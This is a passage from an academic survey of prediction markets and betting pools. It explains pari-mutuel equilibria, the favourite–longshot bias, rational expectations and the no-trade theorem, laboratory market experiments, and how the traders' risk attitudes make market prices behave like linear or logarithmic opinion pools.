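In the third and fourth rows, the two bettors put all their money on different outcomes, and the price depends only on how much money B has. This supports Pennock and Wellman, who do without budgets and rely on risk aversion to limit the bets. But risk neutrality is also part of the problem. A risk-neutral bettor stakes everything on the outcome with the best expected return, even if it is only slightly better than the alternative, so the size of her bet doesn't reflect the strength of her opinion. If A and B had logarithmic utility, they would divide the same budgets in proportion to their probabilities, and the price would be 0.75. Charles Manski's model of prediction markets, discussed in a later section, also combines budgets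 with risk neutrality and gives the same price as the pool.

With many bettors, no single person determines the price unless she has a large share of the money. If we ignore ties, the price is the number q for which the people who give the event a probability above q hold a fraction q of the money. The price still doesn't depend on how far above q their probabilities are.

The method found few users. Pats and Picur noted in 1975 that other researchers had praised it but nobody had tested it. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, tested it on ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, alongside the arithmetic and geometric means of their probabilities. Simple formulas such as the plain average, applied to the probabilities people gave before discussion, generally did as well as the probabilities they gave afterward, which left little reason to prefer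 a more complicated formula. Genest and Zidek (1986) wrote in their review of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions*, that the pari-mutuel approach "has never enjoyed much popularity", which they blamed on its pathological results.

### How a crowd of bettors finds the price

The programme calculates the equilibrium from everyone's beliefs, but a racetrack's operator doesn't know these beliefs. The track displays provisional odds, people respond to them, and the odds change. Norvig (1967), in a second article called *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, proved that prices converge to the same equilibrium in a process of this kind, where a fixed group of people bet repeatedly, each time responding to the prices that the earlier bets produced.

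Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack betting and consensus of subjective probabilities*, modeled track betting more realistically. Bettors arrive one at a time, each with one dollar and with beliefs drawn at random from the same population. Each puts her dollar on the horse with the highest expected return at the current odds and leaves. The proportion of people who hold a given belief replaces the bettor's budget in Eisenberg and Gale's model.

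Suppose half the crowd thinks like A and half like B. While yes has less than 60% of the pot, everybody bets on yes and its share rises. When yes has between 60% and 90%, only the people who think like B bet on it. They place about half of the new bets, so the share of yes falls until it settles at 60%.

In general, let φⱼ(q) be the probability that the next person backs horse j when the current prices are q. In equilibrium, each horse attracts new bets in proportion to the share of the pot it already has, so the equilibrium price list q* is a fixed point of φ. When beliefs vary continuously across the population, Brown and Lin found it easier to prove existence with Brouwer's theorem than to extend the 1959 argument. They then showed that at any prices q

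(q₁/q₁* − 1)(φ₁(q) − q₁*) + … + (qₙ/qₙ* − 1)(φₙ(q) − qₙ*) ≤ 0.

So, on the whole, horses priced above equilibrium receive less than their equilibrium share of new bets, and the prices tend to move towards q*. As the pot grows, a single dollar changes the prices less, so random fluctuations die out and the prices converge to q* with probability 1.

As in Walras's tâtonnement, the displayed prices are provisional. The pool pays everyone at the final prices, so Bertrand's objection about trades at the wrong prices doesn't apply. But Brown and Lin's bettors can't take back a bet when the odds change, and they choose as if the current odds were final. They also learn nothing from the odds about what other people know.

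### Favourites and longshots

Studies of horse races since the 1940s have usually found that favourites return more per dollar than longshots, the horses with little chance of winning. A favourite's share of the pot is smaller than its true chance of winning, and a longshot's share is larger. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. Common explanations are that bettors enjoy risk or misjudge small probabilities, but Brown and Lin showed that the bias can arise even when bettors do neither.

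With two horses, the price of the favourite equals the fraction of bettors who give it a higher probability than its price. Suppose that for any q from 0 to 1, a fraction q² of bettors give the favourite a probability below q. The bettors' average probability is then ⅔, but the price solves 1 − q² = q, which gives about 0.62. If the average is correct, the pool undervalues the favourite even though the bettors are risk-neutral.

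Brown and Lin proved that this happens in every two-horse race where the horses' average probabilities differ and beliefs follow a beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. For races with more horses, they used the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta, and proved that the pool undervalues any horse with an average probability above ½. They calculated examples for races without such a horse.

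| Average probabilities | Equilibrium prices |
|---|---|
| 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 |
| 0.12, 0.12, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 |

If the averages in the second row are the true chances, a dollar bet on a longshot returns less than 80 cents on average, and a dollar bet on a favourite returns about $1.10, before the track takes its cut.

The result depends on how beliefs vary. With a different distribution of beliefs, Brown and Lin found the opposite bias in a race where the favourite had an average probability of 0.52 and a price of 0.53. Studies of actual races in Hong Kong and Japan did not find the usual bias. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Noise, Information and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, offer a model that can explain a bias in either direction. In it, bettors have private information but must bet before they know the final odds, and the bias depends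 on how much information they have relative to noise.

*Parallax and Tax* (2019) compares racetracks and finds that the size of the bias depends on how accurate the track's published predictions are. Disagreement among bettors could explain this only if it were greater where those predictions are poor. Brown and Lin present their account as one cause among several, and this evidence does not support a stronger claim.

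### Betting by proxy

The equilibrium assumes that bettors take prices as given and choose what looks best to them. Freeman and Pennock (2018), in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, studied what happens if bettors think strategically. In their version, each bettor reports her probabilities to a proxy, which keeps moving her money to the outcome with the highest expected return until no proxy can improve its bettor's expected return by moving money. The result is the 1959 equilibrium, calculated from the reported probabilities.

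A proxy whose report equals the price may hold back part of the money. In the example, A's bets of $10 on yes and $40 on no include 16⅔ tickets of each kind, which together pay $16.67 whatever the outcome. A's proxy therefore keeps this sum and stakes only $33.33 on no, which leaves 83⅓ tickets on each side.

Now suppose A knows what B will report and claims a probability of 0.7. The price rises to 0.70, and B's $50 buys about 71.4 yes tickets. A's proxy buys the same number of no tickets for $21.43. A actually believes that each no ticket has a 40% chance of paying a dollar, so she values them at $28.57 in total and expects to gain about $7. With an honest report she would expect to gain nothing. She does even better by claiming slightly less than 0.9, which brings the price close to 0.90. The pool price of 0.60 therefore holds only if A doesn't use her power over the price.

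In earlier work with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, they had proved that no betting scheme can always make honesty the best policy if it also has three other properties:

- nobody who reports honestly expects to lose;
- the organiser never makes a loss;
- no further bet could benefit some bettors without harming others.

The proxy pool has all three properties, so it can't also guarantee honest reports. Freeman and Pennock show that it treats all bettors alike, gives nobody a reason to open several accounts, and leaves no bettor preferring the tickets of someone whose stake she could have matched. It is the only scheme that has all these properties and never makes the organiser a profit, provided the bettors with the most extreme reports don't have too much of the money.

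Freeman and Pennock also prove that a false report can be profitable only if it exactly matches the resulting price, so a bettor has to know a good deal about everyone else's reports to profit from lying. As the number of bettors grows, honest reporting becomes optimal in expectation. To see how often lying would be profitable, they took 1,643 sets of forecasts from an online sports contest, each with between 64 and 1,574 participants, and added randomly generated stakes.

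| Distribution of stakes | Bettors who could gain by lying | Their average expected gain (average stake = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unequal: 20% of people have 80% of the money | 0.07% | 1.55 |
| More equal | less than 0.01% | 0.03 |
| All equal | none | – |

Unequal stakes create more opportunities because large bettors have the most influence on the price. The test supports using the pool for large crowds, but it covers only whether people would report their beliefs honestly. Honest reports from A and B still produce a price of 0.60.

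## Whether prices reveal what traders know: rational expectations, 1976–2026

Eisenberg and Gale's bettors keep their opinions whatever the odds, so the pool only has to balance fixed beliefs. But people often disagree because they have seen different evidence, and then they may change their minds when they see the price. If a geologist starts buying shares in a mining company, other traders may suspect that she has found something and raise their estimates as the price rises. The equilibrium price then has to be consistent with what people infer from it.

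Let s be the list of all traders' private signals, and let a price function P assign a price P(s) to each possible s. Every trader knows P. She sees the price and her own signal, uses Bayes's rule to update her probabilities on this evidence, and chooses the best trade she can afford. P is a rational expectations equilibrium if demand then equals supply at P(s) for every s.

This is a fixed-point condition. Traders' beliefs about how prices depend on signals determine their demands, and their demands determine the prices that clear the market. Those prices must depend on the signals as the traders believed. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) describes how traders could come to hold such beliefs. They observe many past prices and returns until they know how the two are related, and their trades then preserve this relation.

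### Grossman's market

Sanford Grossman worked out the best-known example in 1976, and Liu (2024), in *Grossman (1976) Notes*, gives the derivation in full. A share will pay v dollars, where v has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each of n traders sees a signal yᵢ = v + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent and normal with variance τ². Trader i has the utility function −e^(−aᵢw), where aᵢ measures her risk aversion. There are X shares in all, and we can ignore interest. If her estimate of v is E and its variance is V, she wants to hold

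xᵢ = (E − p)/(aᵢV)

shares at price p.

Suppose first that traders learn nothing from the price. Let μ = 100, σ² = 100 and τ² = 400, and let four traders, each with aᵢ = 0.01, share a supply of 8. Their signals are 90, 110, 110 and 130. Each trader gives their own signal a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²) = 0.2, so their estimates are 98, 102, 102 and 106, each with a variance of 80. The market clears at $100.40. The most pessimistic trader sells 3 shares short, the most optimistic holds 7, and the others hold 2 each.

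But a trader who knows that the price is always 78.4 plus 0.2 times the average signal can work out the average signal from the price. At a price of $100.40, it is 110. An average of four signals should get a weight of 0.5, so this trader estimates v at 105, with a variance of only 50, and wants 9.2 shares. If all four traders do this, they want 36.8 shares in total, but only 8 exist, so $100.40 no longer clears the market.

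Grossman's equilibrium price is

p = (1 − k)μ + kȳ − (1 − k)σ²X/(1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ), with k = σ²/(σ² + τ²/n),

where ȳ is the average signal. This price rises with ȳ, so everyone can infer ȳ from it. A trader who knows ȳ learns nothing more about v from her own signal, because all the signals are equally accurate and the average already includes hers. All traders therefore have the same estimate, (1 − k)μ + kȳ, with variance (1 − k)σ². Putting these into the formula for xᵢ and adding up gives a total demand of exactly X. In the example, the price is $104, a dollar below the common estimate to compensate for risk, and each trader holds two shares. With 100 such traders, k would be 0.96, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from about $7 to about $2.

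Each trader expects v to be a dollar more than the price, so she wants two shares whatever the price and whatever her own signal. Given these demands, the market would clear at any price. The definition of equilibrium selects $104, but it does not explain how the price comes to reflect the traders' signals if no trader acts on her own signal.

### Kreps's example and Radner's theorem

Glycopantis and Yannelis point out in *Non Implementation of REE Allocations as a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that even economies that look well behaved may have no rational expectations equilibrium, and they cite an example that David Kreps published in 1977. In one small economy with this problem, traders A and B each own one unit of good X and one of good Y, and two states are equally likely. A knows which state has occurred, and she spends ⅔ of her income on X in state 1 and ⅓ in state 2. B would spend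 ⅓ on X in state 1 and ⅔ in state 2 if he knew the state, but he spends half if he doesn't. If prices sum to 1, the price of X is the average of the fractions that A and B spend on it.

| | Price of X in state 1 | Price of X in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B knows the state | ½ | ½ |
| B does not know the state | 7/12 | 5/12 |

Assuming that B learns the state from the price leads to a contradiction, and so does assuming that he doesn't. If he learns it, the price is the same in both states, so he can't have learned the state from it. If he doesn't, the price differs between the states, so he could have learned the state from it.

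The example needs an exact coincidence. If A spent 0.7 of her income on X in state 1, the prices with B informed would be about 0.517 and 0.5 in the two states, and B could tell the states apart. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, proved that such coincidences are exceptional in a model of asset trading. If traders' initial information can take only finitely many forms, almost every economy has an equilibrium in which prices reveal all of it to everyone. This is because the prices that would clear the market if everyone had all the traders' information almost always differ from one case to the next. Traders can therefore infer the information from them, so these prices are an equilibrium.

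*The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) reviews this literature, including a counterexample to existence and the results showing that an equilibrium typically exists. When signals can vary continuously, those results require the information to have few dimensions relative to the number of prices, because one price can't normally reveal two unrelated numbers. One price is enough in Grossman's model because traders need to learn only the average of their signals.

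Radner's theorem answers Kreps mathematically, but it requires a great deal of traders. B has to notice a price difference of less than 0.02 and know A's tastes well enough to interpret it.

### Who would pay for information

In Grossman's market, a trader with no signal would do as well as the others, since she could infer the average signal from the price. If signals cost money, she would rather not buy one. But if no one buys a signal, the price contains no information, and someone may then profit from buying one. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a competitive market can't be in equilibrium if information is costly and prices reveal all of it.

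Their solution was to make the price noisy. A share pays v = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ at a cost of c dollars, and nobody can learn ε. The supply of shares per trader, x, varies at random, and traders don't observe it. A high price might therefore mean that informed traders have good news, or only that few shares are for sale. If a fraction λ of traders are informed, an uninformed trader can infer from the price only the number

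w = θ − (a · Var(ε)/λ)(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average supply. This is θ plus noise, and the noise shrinks as λ grows, because informed traders' demand then has more influence on the price.

Traders buy information until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. This happens when

Var(v | w) = e^(2ac) Var(v | θ),

so that the remaining uncertainty of the uninformed exceeds that of the informed by a factor that depends only on risk aversion and the cost of information. The amount of noise in the supply does not appear in the equation. If the supply becomes noisier, more people buy information, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before. The table gives an example in which θ and ε each have a variance of 100, a is 0.01 and information costs $10.

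| Standard deviation of supply per trader | Traders who buy information | Variation in θ that the price explains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 shares | 75% | 78% |
| 2 shares | 38% | 78% |
| 1 share | 19% | 78% |
| 0 | no equilibrium | – |

If the cost of information fell to $1, the price in the third row would explain 98% of the variation in θ, and 70% of traders would be informed. Cheap information can therefore make prices nearly as informative as in Grossman's model. But as the noise shrinks towards zero, the informed fraction and the volume of trade also shrink towards zero, and when there is no noise, there is no equilibrium.

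Grossman and Stiglitz also argued that when information is costly, markets can't have one security for every state, as Arrow's scheme requires. If a market opened in a claim that pays a dollar when the share does better than average, uninformed traders would see two prices, from which they could generally work out both θ and x. Noise would then no longer hide θ, and there would be no equilibrium. This argument assumes that the new market has no random supply of its own.

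The outcome changes if traders recognise their own effect on the price. Hu and Qin (2006) studied Grossman's original market with costly signals and found that an equilibrium does exist, but nobody buys information in it. Even the first buyer would gain nothing, since the price would reveal her signal to everyone. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, each trader is too small to affect the price, so the first buyer expects to keep her advantage.

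### The no-trade theorem

Private information may give people no reason to trade even if it is free. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, illustrate this with a one-dollar bet on an event. The first person would bet that it happens, and the second that it doesn't. Both know how likely each combination of the event and a number x is:

| x | Event happens | Event does not happen |
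|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person learns only whether x is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5. The second learns only whether it is 1, 2 or 3, or 4 or 5. Suppose x is 3. The first person knows that x is 3 or 4, which makes the event ⅔ likely. The second knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event ⅓ likely. Both want to bet, and each can work out that the other's information also favours betting. But they can take the reasoning further:

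1. If x is 1, the second person knows it and refuses, because the event is then 80% likely.
2. So if the first person learns that x is 1 or 2, the bet can go ahead only if x is 2. The event is then only 25% likely, and she refuses.
3. By the same reasoning, the first person refuses if x is 5, so the second refuses if he learns that x is 4 or 5.
4. So when the first person learns that x is 3 or 4, the bet can go ahead only if x is 3. The event is then exactly 50% likely.

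She has nothing to gain on average, so if she is even slightly risk-averse she refuses.

The general theorem assumes that every trader is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and that the traders had already made every mutually beneficial trade in claims on the outcome before anyone received private information. It also assumes that they agree on how likely each signal is given each outcome, though they may disagree about how likely the outcomes are. If, once they have private information, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts some further trade (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then every trader is indifferent between that trade and none. If all are strictly risk-averse, the trade must be zero.

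To prove this, let R be the set of circumstances in which the acceptance is common knowledge. Every trader can tell whether R has occurred, and if it has, she accepts the trade whatever else she learns. Consider a contract, signed before anyone learned anything, to make the trade if R occurs and do nothing otherwise. Nobody would expect to lose by it, and anyone who strictly gains from the trade would expect to gain. Replace the contract's payments with their average for each outcome. The traders agree on these averages by the third assumption, and since they don't like risk, they find the averages at least as good as the original payments. If anyone strictly gained, a beneficial trade would have remained at the start, contrary to the second assumption. If all the traders were strictly risk-averse and indifferent to a nonzero trade, they would have preferred half of it to none, which leads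 to the same contradiction.

The third assumption separates differences of opinion from differences of information. A trader who has always thought rain more likely than her neighbours do has already bet on it. Information she receives later can change the price but gives her no reason to bet again.

Prices can move without any trade, and Milgrom and Stokey show that the changes are easier to interpret than the prices themselves. After traders receive their signals, there is an equilibrium in which each new state price is proportional to the old one multiplied by the probability of everyone's signals in that state. The two farmers in an earlier section thought a wet year and a dry year equally likely, but the wet security cost ⅓ and the dry one ⅔, because money was worth more to them in a dry year. Suppose their private forecasts, taken together, are three times as likely before a wet year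 as before a dry one. The probability of a wet year rises to 0.75, but the price of the wet security rises only to 0.6, so the price still understates the probability. The ratio of the wet price to the dry price, however, triples from ½ to 1½, which exactly matches the strength of the evidence.

People can trade on information only if at least one assumption fails. They may still have risks to insure, or lack the securities to do so, or disagree about what a piece of news means. They may also stop reasoning after the first step, as the two bettors above would have to. In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, the random supply makes trade possible, because a buyer can't tell whether she is facing someone with bad news or someone who simply has shares to sell. Kreps had also proved that pure speculation is impossible. Tirole takes this result to refute the idea that private information alone can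 explain speculation among people who start with the same beliefs and learn from prices.

### Plott and Sunder's laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows every trader's information and can check whether prices reflect it. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran eleven such markets and reported the results in a 1983 working paper, *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, whose final version appeared in 1988. In each market, eight or twelve students traded securities whose dividend at the end of each period depended on which of three states, x, y or z, had occurred. If the state was x, half the traders learned that it was not y and the other half that it was not z. No trader knew the state, but together they had enough information to identify it.

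The experiment had three series. Series A had one security, whose dividends differed between traders. Series B also had dividends that differed between traders, but it had three securities, each of which paid in only one state, like Arrow securities. Series C had one security with the same dividends for all traders. According to Plott and Sunder, rational expectations theory predicted that all three series would perform identically.

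They compared this prediction with that of the rival prior-information model, in which traders use only their own clue and the price equals the highest private estimate. These are the results from one series C market, in francs, the experiment's currency.

| State | Dividend | Highest private estimate | Average price when the state last occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 210 | 50 |
| y | 240 | 317 | 240 |
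| z | 490 | 317 | 489 |

Rational expectations also predicted prices better than the prior-information model in series B, where traders achieved around 90% of the possible gains from trade. In series A, traders achieved 47% on average, and the prior-information model had smaller price errors in seven of eight markets. In one of these markets, prices ended up roughly the same in every state.

Plott and Sunder suspected that traders in series A couldn't interpret one another's bids. A high bid might come from a trader with good information or from one with high dividends. With three securities, a trader who knows that the state is not y can safely offer to sell the y security, which is worth nothing, and the others can guess why. Trading opened with such an offer in 12 of 18 periods, whereas chance alone would have produced one in about a fifth of them.

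The successes rested on only five markets and have not held up well. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated series B and C in a preregistered study with four times as much data. In one period of a series B market, the state was x and the x security was worth 230 francs to some traders. Its average price was 215 francs in the original experiment and 98 in the replication. Across the two series, the prior-information model now predicted prices with smaller average errors than rational expectations did. Rational expectations still did better on some measures, such as predicting who held the securities at the end of series B.

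The choice of participants may explain part of the difference, because the original traders were mostly business students or students at the California Institute of Technology, while the new ones were undergraduates at Chapman University. Experience probably isn't the main explanation, because sessions with experienced traders did no better in the replication. In a 1990 study by Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm, by contrast, markets pooled information better when traders were experienced and knew everyone's dividends (reviewed in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). In a later version of their study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues combined features of the original designs and did find robust pooling. Markets can therefore pool information, but suitable securities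 and well-informed traders don't guarantee that they will.

### Traders who learn by machine

Rational expectations theory assumes that traders have learned exactly how prices are related to values. Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, ask what happens if traders learn this from past data with a standard algorithm. Their market follows a 1980 model by Martin Hellwig, which adds random supply to Grossman's model. The market has several types of trader, each with its own signals. In Hellwig's model, as the supply noise vanishes, the price becomes as informative as all the signals together.

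In the new model, traders replace Bayes's rule with a Chow–Liu tree. This algorithm approximates the relations among many variables by a network without loops, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. It picks the network that fits the data best. A trader with one signal has three variables, the value v, her signal s and the price p, so the algorithm keeps two of the three links and drops the one with the weakest correlation:

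- If it drops the link between s and p, she uses both to estimate v, as if their errors were unrelated.
- If it drops the link between v and s, she uses only the price.
- If it drops the link between v and p, she uses only her signal.

An equilibrium is a price function and a distribution of trees among the traders such that the market always clears and every trader's tree is one of the best fits to the resulting data. By the first theorem, an equilibrium exists whenever the supply is at all random. For any distribution of trees, exactly one linear price function clears the market. That price function determines which trees fit best, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of the resulting correspondence from distributions to distributions.

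The main theorem is that, with at least two types of trader, the squared correlation between price and value stays at least a fixed amount δ > 0 below the level that all the signals together would give, however small the supply noise. If the price came arbitrarily close to that level, it would be more strongly correlated with each signal than the value is, so the algorithm would link every signal to the price and not to the value. All traders would then ignore their own signals, and the price could contain no information, which is a contradiction. The same puzzle arises in Grossman's market, but here it limits what the price can reveal.

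If each type has one signal, the value and the signal errors all have the same variance, and the supply noise is small, the model gives the following figures.

| Types of trader | Variation in value explained by all signals together | Variation in value explained by the price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% |

With five types and baseline noise, only about 0.4% of traders use their own signals. When noise falls, this fraction falls in proportion, as the informed fraction does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, so the price becomes no clearer. As the number of types grows, the price approaches full information, but more slowly than with Bayesian traders. The price always leaves out some information, so private information keeps some value. Ellis and colleagues offer this as a reason why firms keep paying for trading algorithms.

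The theorem depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. Ellis and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that computing with many variables is hard, but a trader with only a price and one signal could run an ordinary linear regression on the same data and get the Bayesian answer. Their argument is more persuasive for markets with thousands of related prices, although their model has only one price.

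## Equilibrium prices as opinion pools, 1989–2026

Suppose now that traders don't revise their probabilities when they see the price, as Eisenberg and Gale's bettors don't. The market then turns their probabilities into an equilibrium price, so it works as an opinion pool, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Statisticians mostly use two such formulas. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, while the logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to 1. Which of these a market follows, if either, depends on its traders' attitudes to risk.

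Most economists who studied securities markets assumed that traders share the same beliefs. As Pennock and Wellman note, Hal Varian presented a model in 1989 in which traders have different beliefs, and examined how the size of those differences affects asset prices and trading volume. Pennock and Wellman's own 1997 model treats the price as a summary of traders' beliefs.

In the simplest case there is one contract, which costs q and pays a dollar if some event happens. Trader i gives the event probability πᵢ and starts with wealth wᵢ, which doesn't depend on the event. If she buys x contracts, she ends up with wᵢ + (1 − q)x if the event happens and wᵢ − qx if it doesn't. A negative x means she sells. In equilibrium all the trades sum to zero. The running example is again A, who gives the event a probability of 0.6, and B, who gives it 0.9.

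### Constant risk aversion gives the logarithmic pool

Pennock and Wellman assume the utility function −e^(−aᵢw), under which a trader's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on her wealth. She stops buying when one more contract would add as much expected utility through the event happening as it would cost her through the event not happening:

πᵢ(1 − q)e^(−aᵢ(1−q)x) = (1 − πᵢ)q e^(aᵢqx).

Write L(π) for the log odds, log(π/(1 − π)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

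x = (L(πᵢ) − L(q))/aᵢ.

She buys if her log odds are higher than those of the price, in proportion to the difference and to her risk tolerance, 1/aᵢ. Setting the sum of all trades to zero gives the equilibrium price:

L(q) = α₁L(π₁) + … + αₘL(πₘ), with αᵢ = (1/aᵢ)/(1/a₁ + … + 1/aₘ).

This is the logarithmic pool, since averaging log odds gives the log of the geometric mean of the odds. A's odds are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 9 to 1. If they have equal risk tolerance, the equilibrium odds are √(1.5 × 9), or about 3.67 to 1, and the price is about 0.79. If B has twice A's tolerance, the price is about 0.83.

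Pennock and Wellman list several properties of this price:

- It lies between the lowest and the highest of the traders' probabilities, so if everyone agrees, it equals their common probability.
- If one trader raises her probability and nobody else changes theirs, the price rises.
- Multiplying everyone's risk aversion by the same number leaves the price unchanged.
- If every trader's probability changes from πᵢ to 1 − πᵢ, the price changes from q to 1 − q.
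- As one trader's risk aversion falls towards zero, the price approaches her probability.

They assume that no trader gives any outcome a probability of zero. Otherwise a single trader who is certain an event won't happen makes the geometric mean of its probabilities zero, whatever the others think.

The group also behaves like one rational trader. Pennock and Wellman's "super-agent" has the equilibrium price q* as her probability and the sum of everyone's risk tolerances as her own. At any price q, the group's total demand is

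(L(π₁) − L(q))/a₁ + … + (L(πₘ) − L(q))/aₘ = (1/a₁ + … + 1/aₘ)(L(q*) − L(q)),

which is exactly what the super-agent would demand. If A and B both have a = 0.01 and the price is 0.80, A wants to sell 98 contracts and B wants to buy 81. The super-agent would sell the difference of 17. An outsider who observed only the total couldn't tell the group from one person who is more willing to take risks than any of its members. The same is true of any subgroup.

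The statistician Mike West had derived a similar formula in 1984, without the rescaling. For A and B it gives √(0.6 × 0.9), about 0.73, for the event and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for its opposite. West used the amount by which their sum falls short of 1 as a measure of disagreement. He assumed that a group is indifferent between a set of contracts and the sums of money that its members individually consider equally good. Pennock and Wellman object that people who disagree should prefer the contracts, because they can trade them to everyone's benefit. They suspect that this explains the rescaling, but they don't prove it.

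### Logarithmic utility gives the average

If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the best trade is

x = wᵢ(πᵢ − q)/(q(1 − q)).

Demand now rises in a straight line with the trader's probability and in proportion to her wealth. Setting the sum of the trades to zero gives

q = (w₁π₁ + … + wₘπₘ)/(w₁ + … + wₘ),

a linear pool with wealth as the weights. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived this formula. With $100 each, A and B trade 80 contracts at a price of 0.75. If A has $50 and B has $150, the price is 0.825.

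The price is therefore the simple average of traders' beliefs if wealth and beliefs are unrelated. Gjerstad (2004) proved this in concurrent work, *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. If the traders who think the event likely are also richer, the price is higher than that average. He and Treich (2012) show in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* that the difference equals the covariance of beliefs and wealth divided by average wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the wealth-weighted average may be the better forecast if the richer traders got rich by being accurate in the past.

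### Risk neutrality gives only bounds

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justifies reading a price as a probability and complained that empirical researchers had been "uncomfortably vague" about it. The traders in his model are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. They therefore bet as in Eisenberg and Gale's pool, and when there are many of them, the price equals the fraction of traders who assign the event a probability above that price.

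This says little about the average belief. Suppose the price is q. The average is lowest if a fraction q of traders give the event a probability just above q and everyone else gives it zero, which makes the average about q². It is highest if a fraction 1 − q give it a probability just below q and everyone else is certain of it, which makes the average about q(1 − q) + q. So the average belief can be anywhere between

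q² and 2q − q².

The price is the midpoint of this interval. At a price of 0.50, the average belief can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, but at a price of 0.95 it must be between about 0.90 and 1. Manski's example is a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. It cost 75 cents in early October 2002, which other researchers had read as a 75% probability of war. In Manski's model, this price implies that three quarters of traders put the probability above 0.75, while the average belief was between 0.56 and 0.94.

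The result still holds if traders learn from the price by moving their probabilities part of the way towards it, because nobody changes sides and so the price stays the same. Manski assumes that traders only buy, either the contract or its opposite. In *Equilibrium in Prediction Markets with Buyers and Sellers*, Agrawal, Megiddo and Armbruster (2009) proved that letting traders sell as well, with a deposit large enough to cover their losses, leads to the same equilibrium prices. They also extended Manski's condition to any number of outcomes. The price of each outcome equals the share of all money held by traders for whom that outcome offers the best expected return.

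### Three prices for the same opinions

The table gives the equilibrium price for several pairs of traders with equal budgets, equal wealth or equal risk tolerance, whichever applies.

| The two probabilities | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility | Constant risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
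| 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These are points on one scale, given by γ in the utility function w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), which measures risk aversion relative to wealth. Traders are risk-neutral if γ is 0, and the function approaches the logarithm as γ approaches 1. With equal wealth, A and B produce the following prices.

| γ | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 3 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | close to 0.79 |

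When γ is very large, traders risk only a small part of their wealth, so their risk aversion hardly changes with the outcome and the price approaches the logarithmic pool.

He and Treich quote a 2008 article by Arrow and colleagues, according to which a price of 53 cents can mean that the market "believes" a candidate has a 53% chance of winning. The table shows that this is false if the market's "belief" is a number that depends only on what traders believe. Another example from He and Treich shows the same thing without changing the type of utility function. Two traders with constant risk aversion give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With these beliefs fixed, the price is 0.25 if the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, and 0.75 if the pessimist is three times as risk-averse as the optimist.

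There may be more than one equilibrium price. With the utility function −(1 − w)² and wealth of ½ each, the same two traders have equilibria at about 0.24, 0.50 and 0.76. He and Treich prove that there can't be multiple equilibria if traders become no more risk-averse as they get richer, a condition that all the utility functions in the tables meet.

None of these prices is necessarily the best estimate of the event's probability. Suppose A and B both started at ½ and reached 0.6 and 0.9 through independent evidence. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, which gives 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. That is higher than either opinion, so no average of the two can produce it. For the price to reach 0.93, traders would have to learn from one another, as they do in the rational expectations models. But if B has already seen A's evidence, the best estimate is B's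 0.9.

### Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reply

Manski described his assumptions as a possible "best-case scenario" for interpreting prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that they are the worst case, because a risk-neutral trader bets everything she has on even a tiny difference between her belief and the price. A trader with ordinary risk aversion bets an amount roughly proportional to the difference, as long as the difference is within 10 to 20 percentage points.

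They calculated prices for traders whose beliefs are spread evenly over a range of 10 points, with γ between 0 and 20. The price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. Doubling the range increased the gaps, but they remained small at standard levels of risk aversion. Gjerstad obtained similar results with much more disagreement. In his examples, beliefs covered a range of at least 60 points, with most traders near the middle. The price was within 0.8 cents of the average belief for γ between 0.68 and 0.97, a range that an earlier empirical study had estimated.

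To find out how much people actually disagree, Wolfers and Zitzewitz turned to three sets of data.

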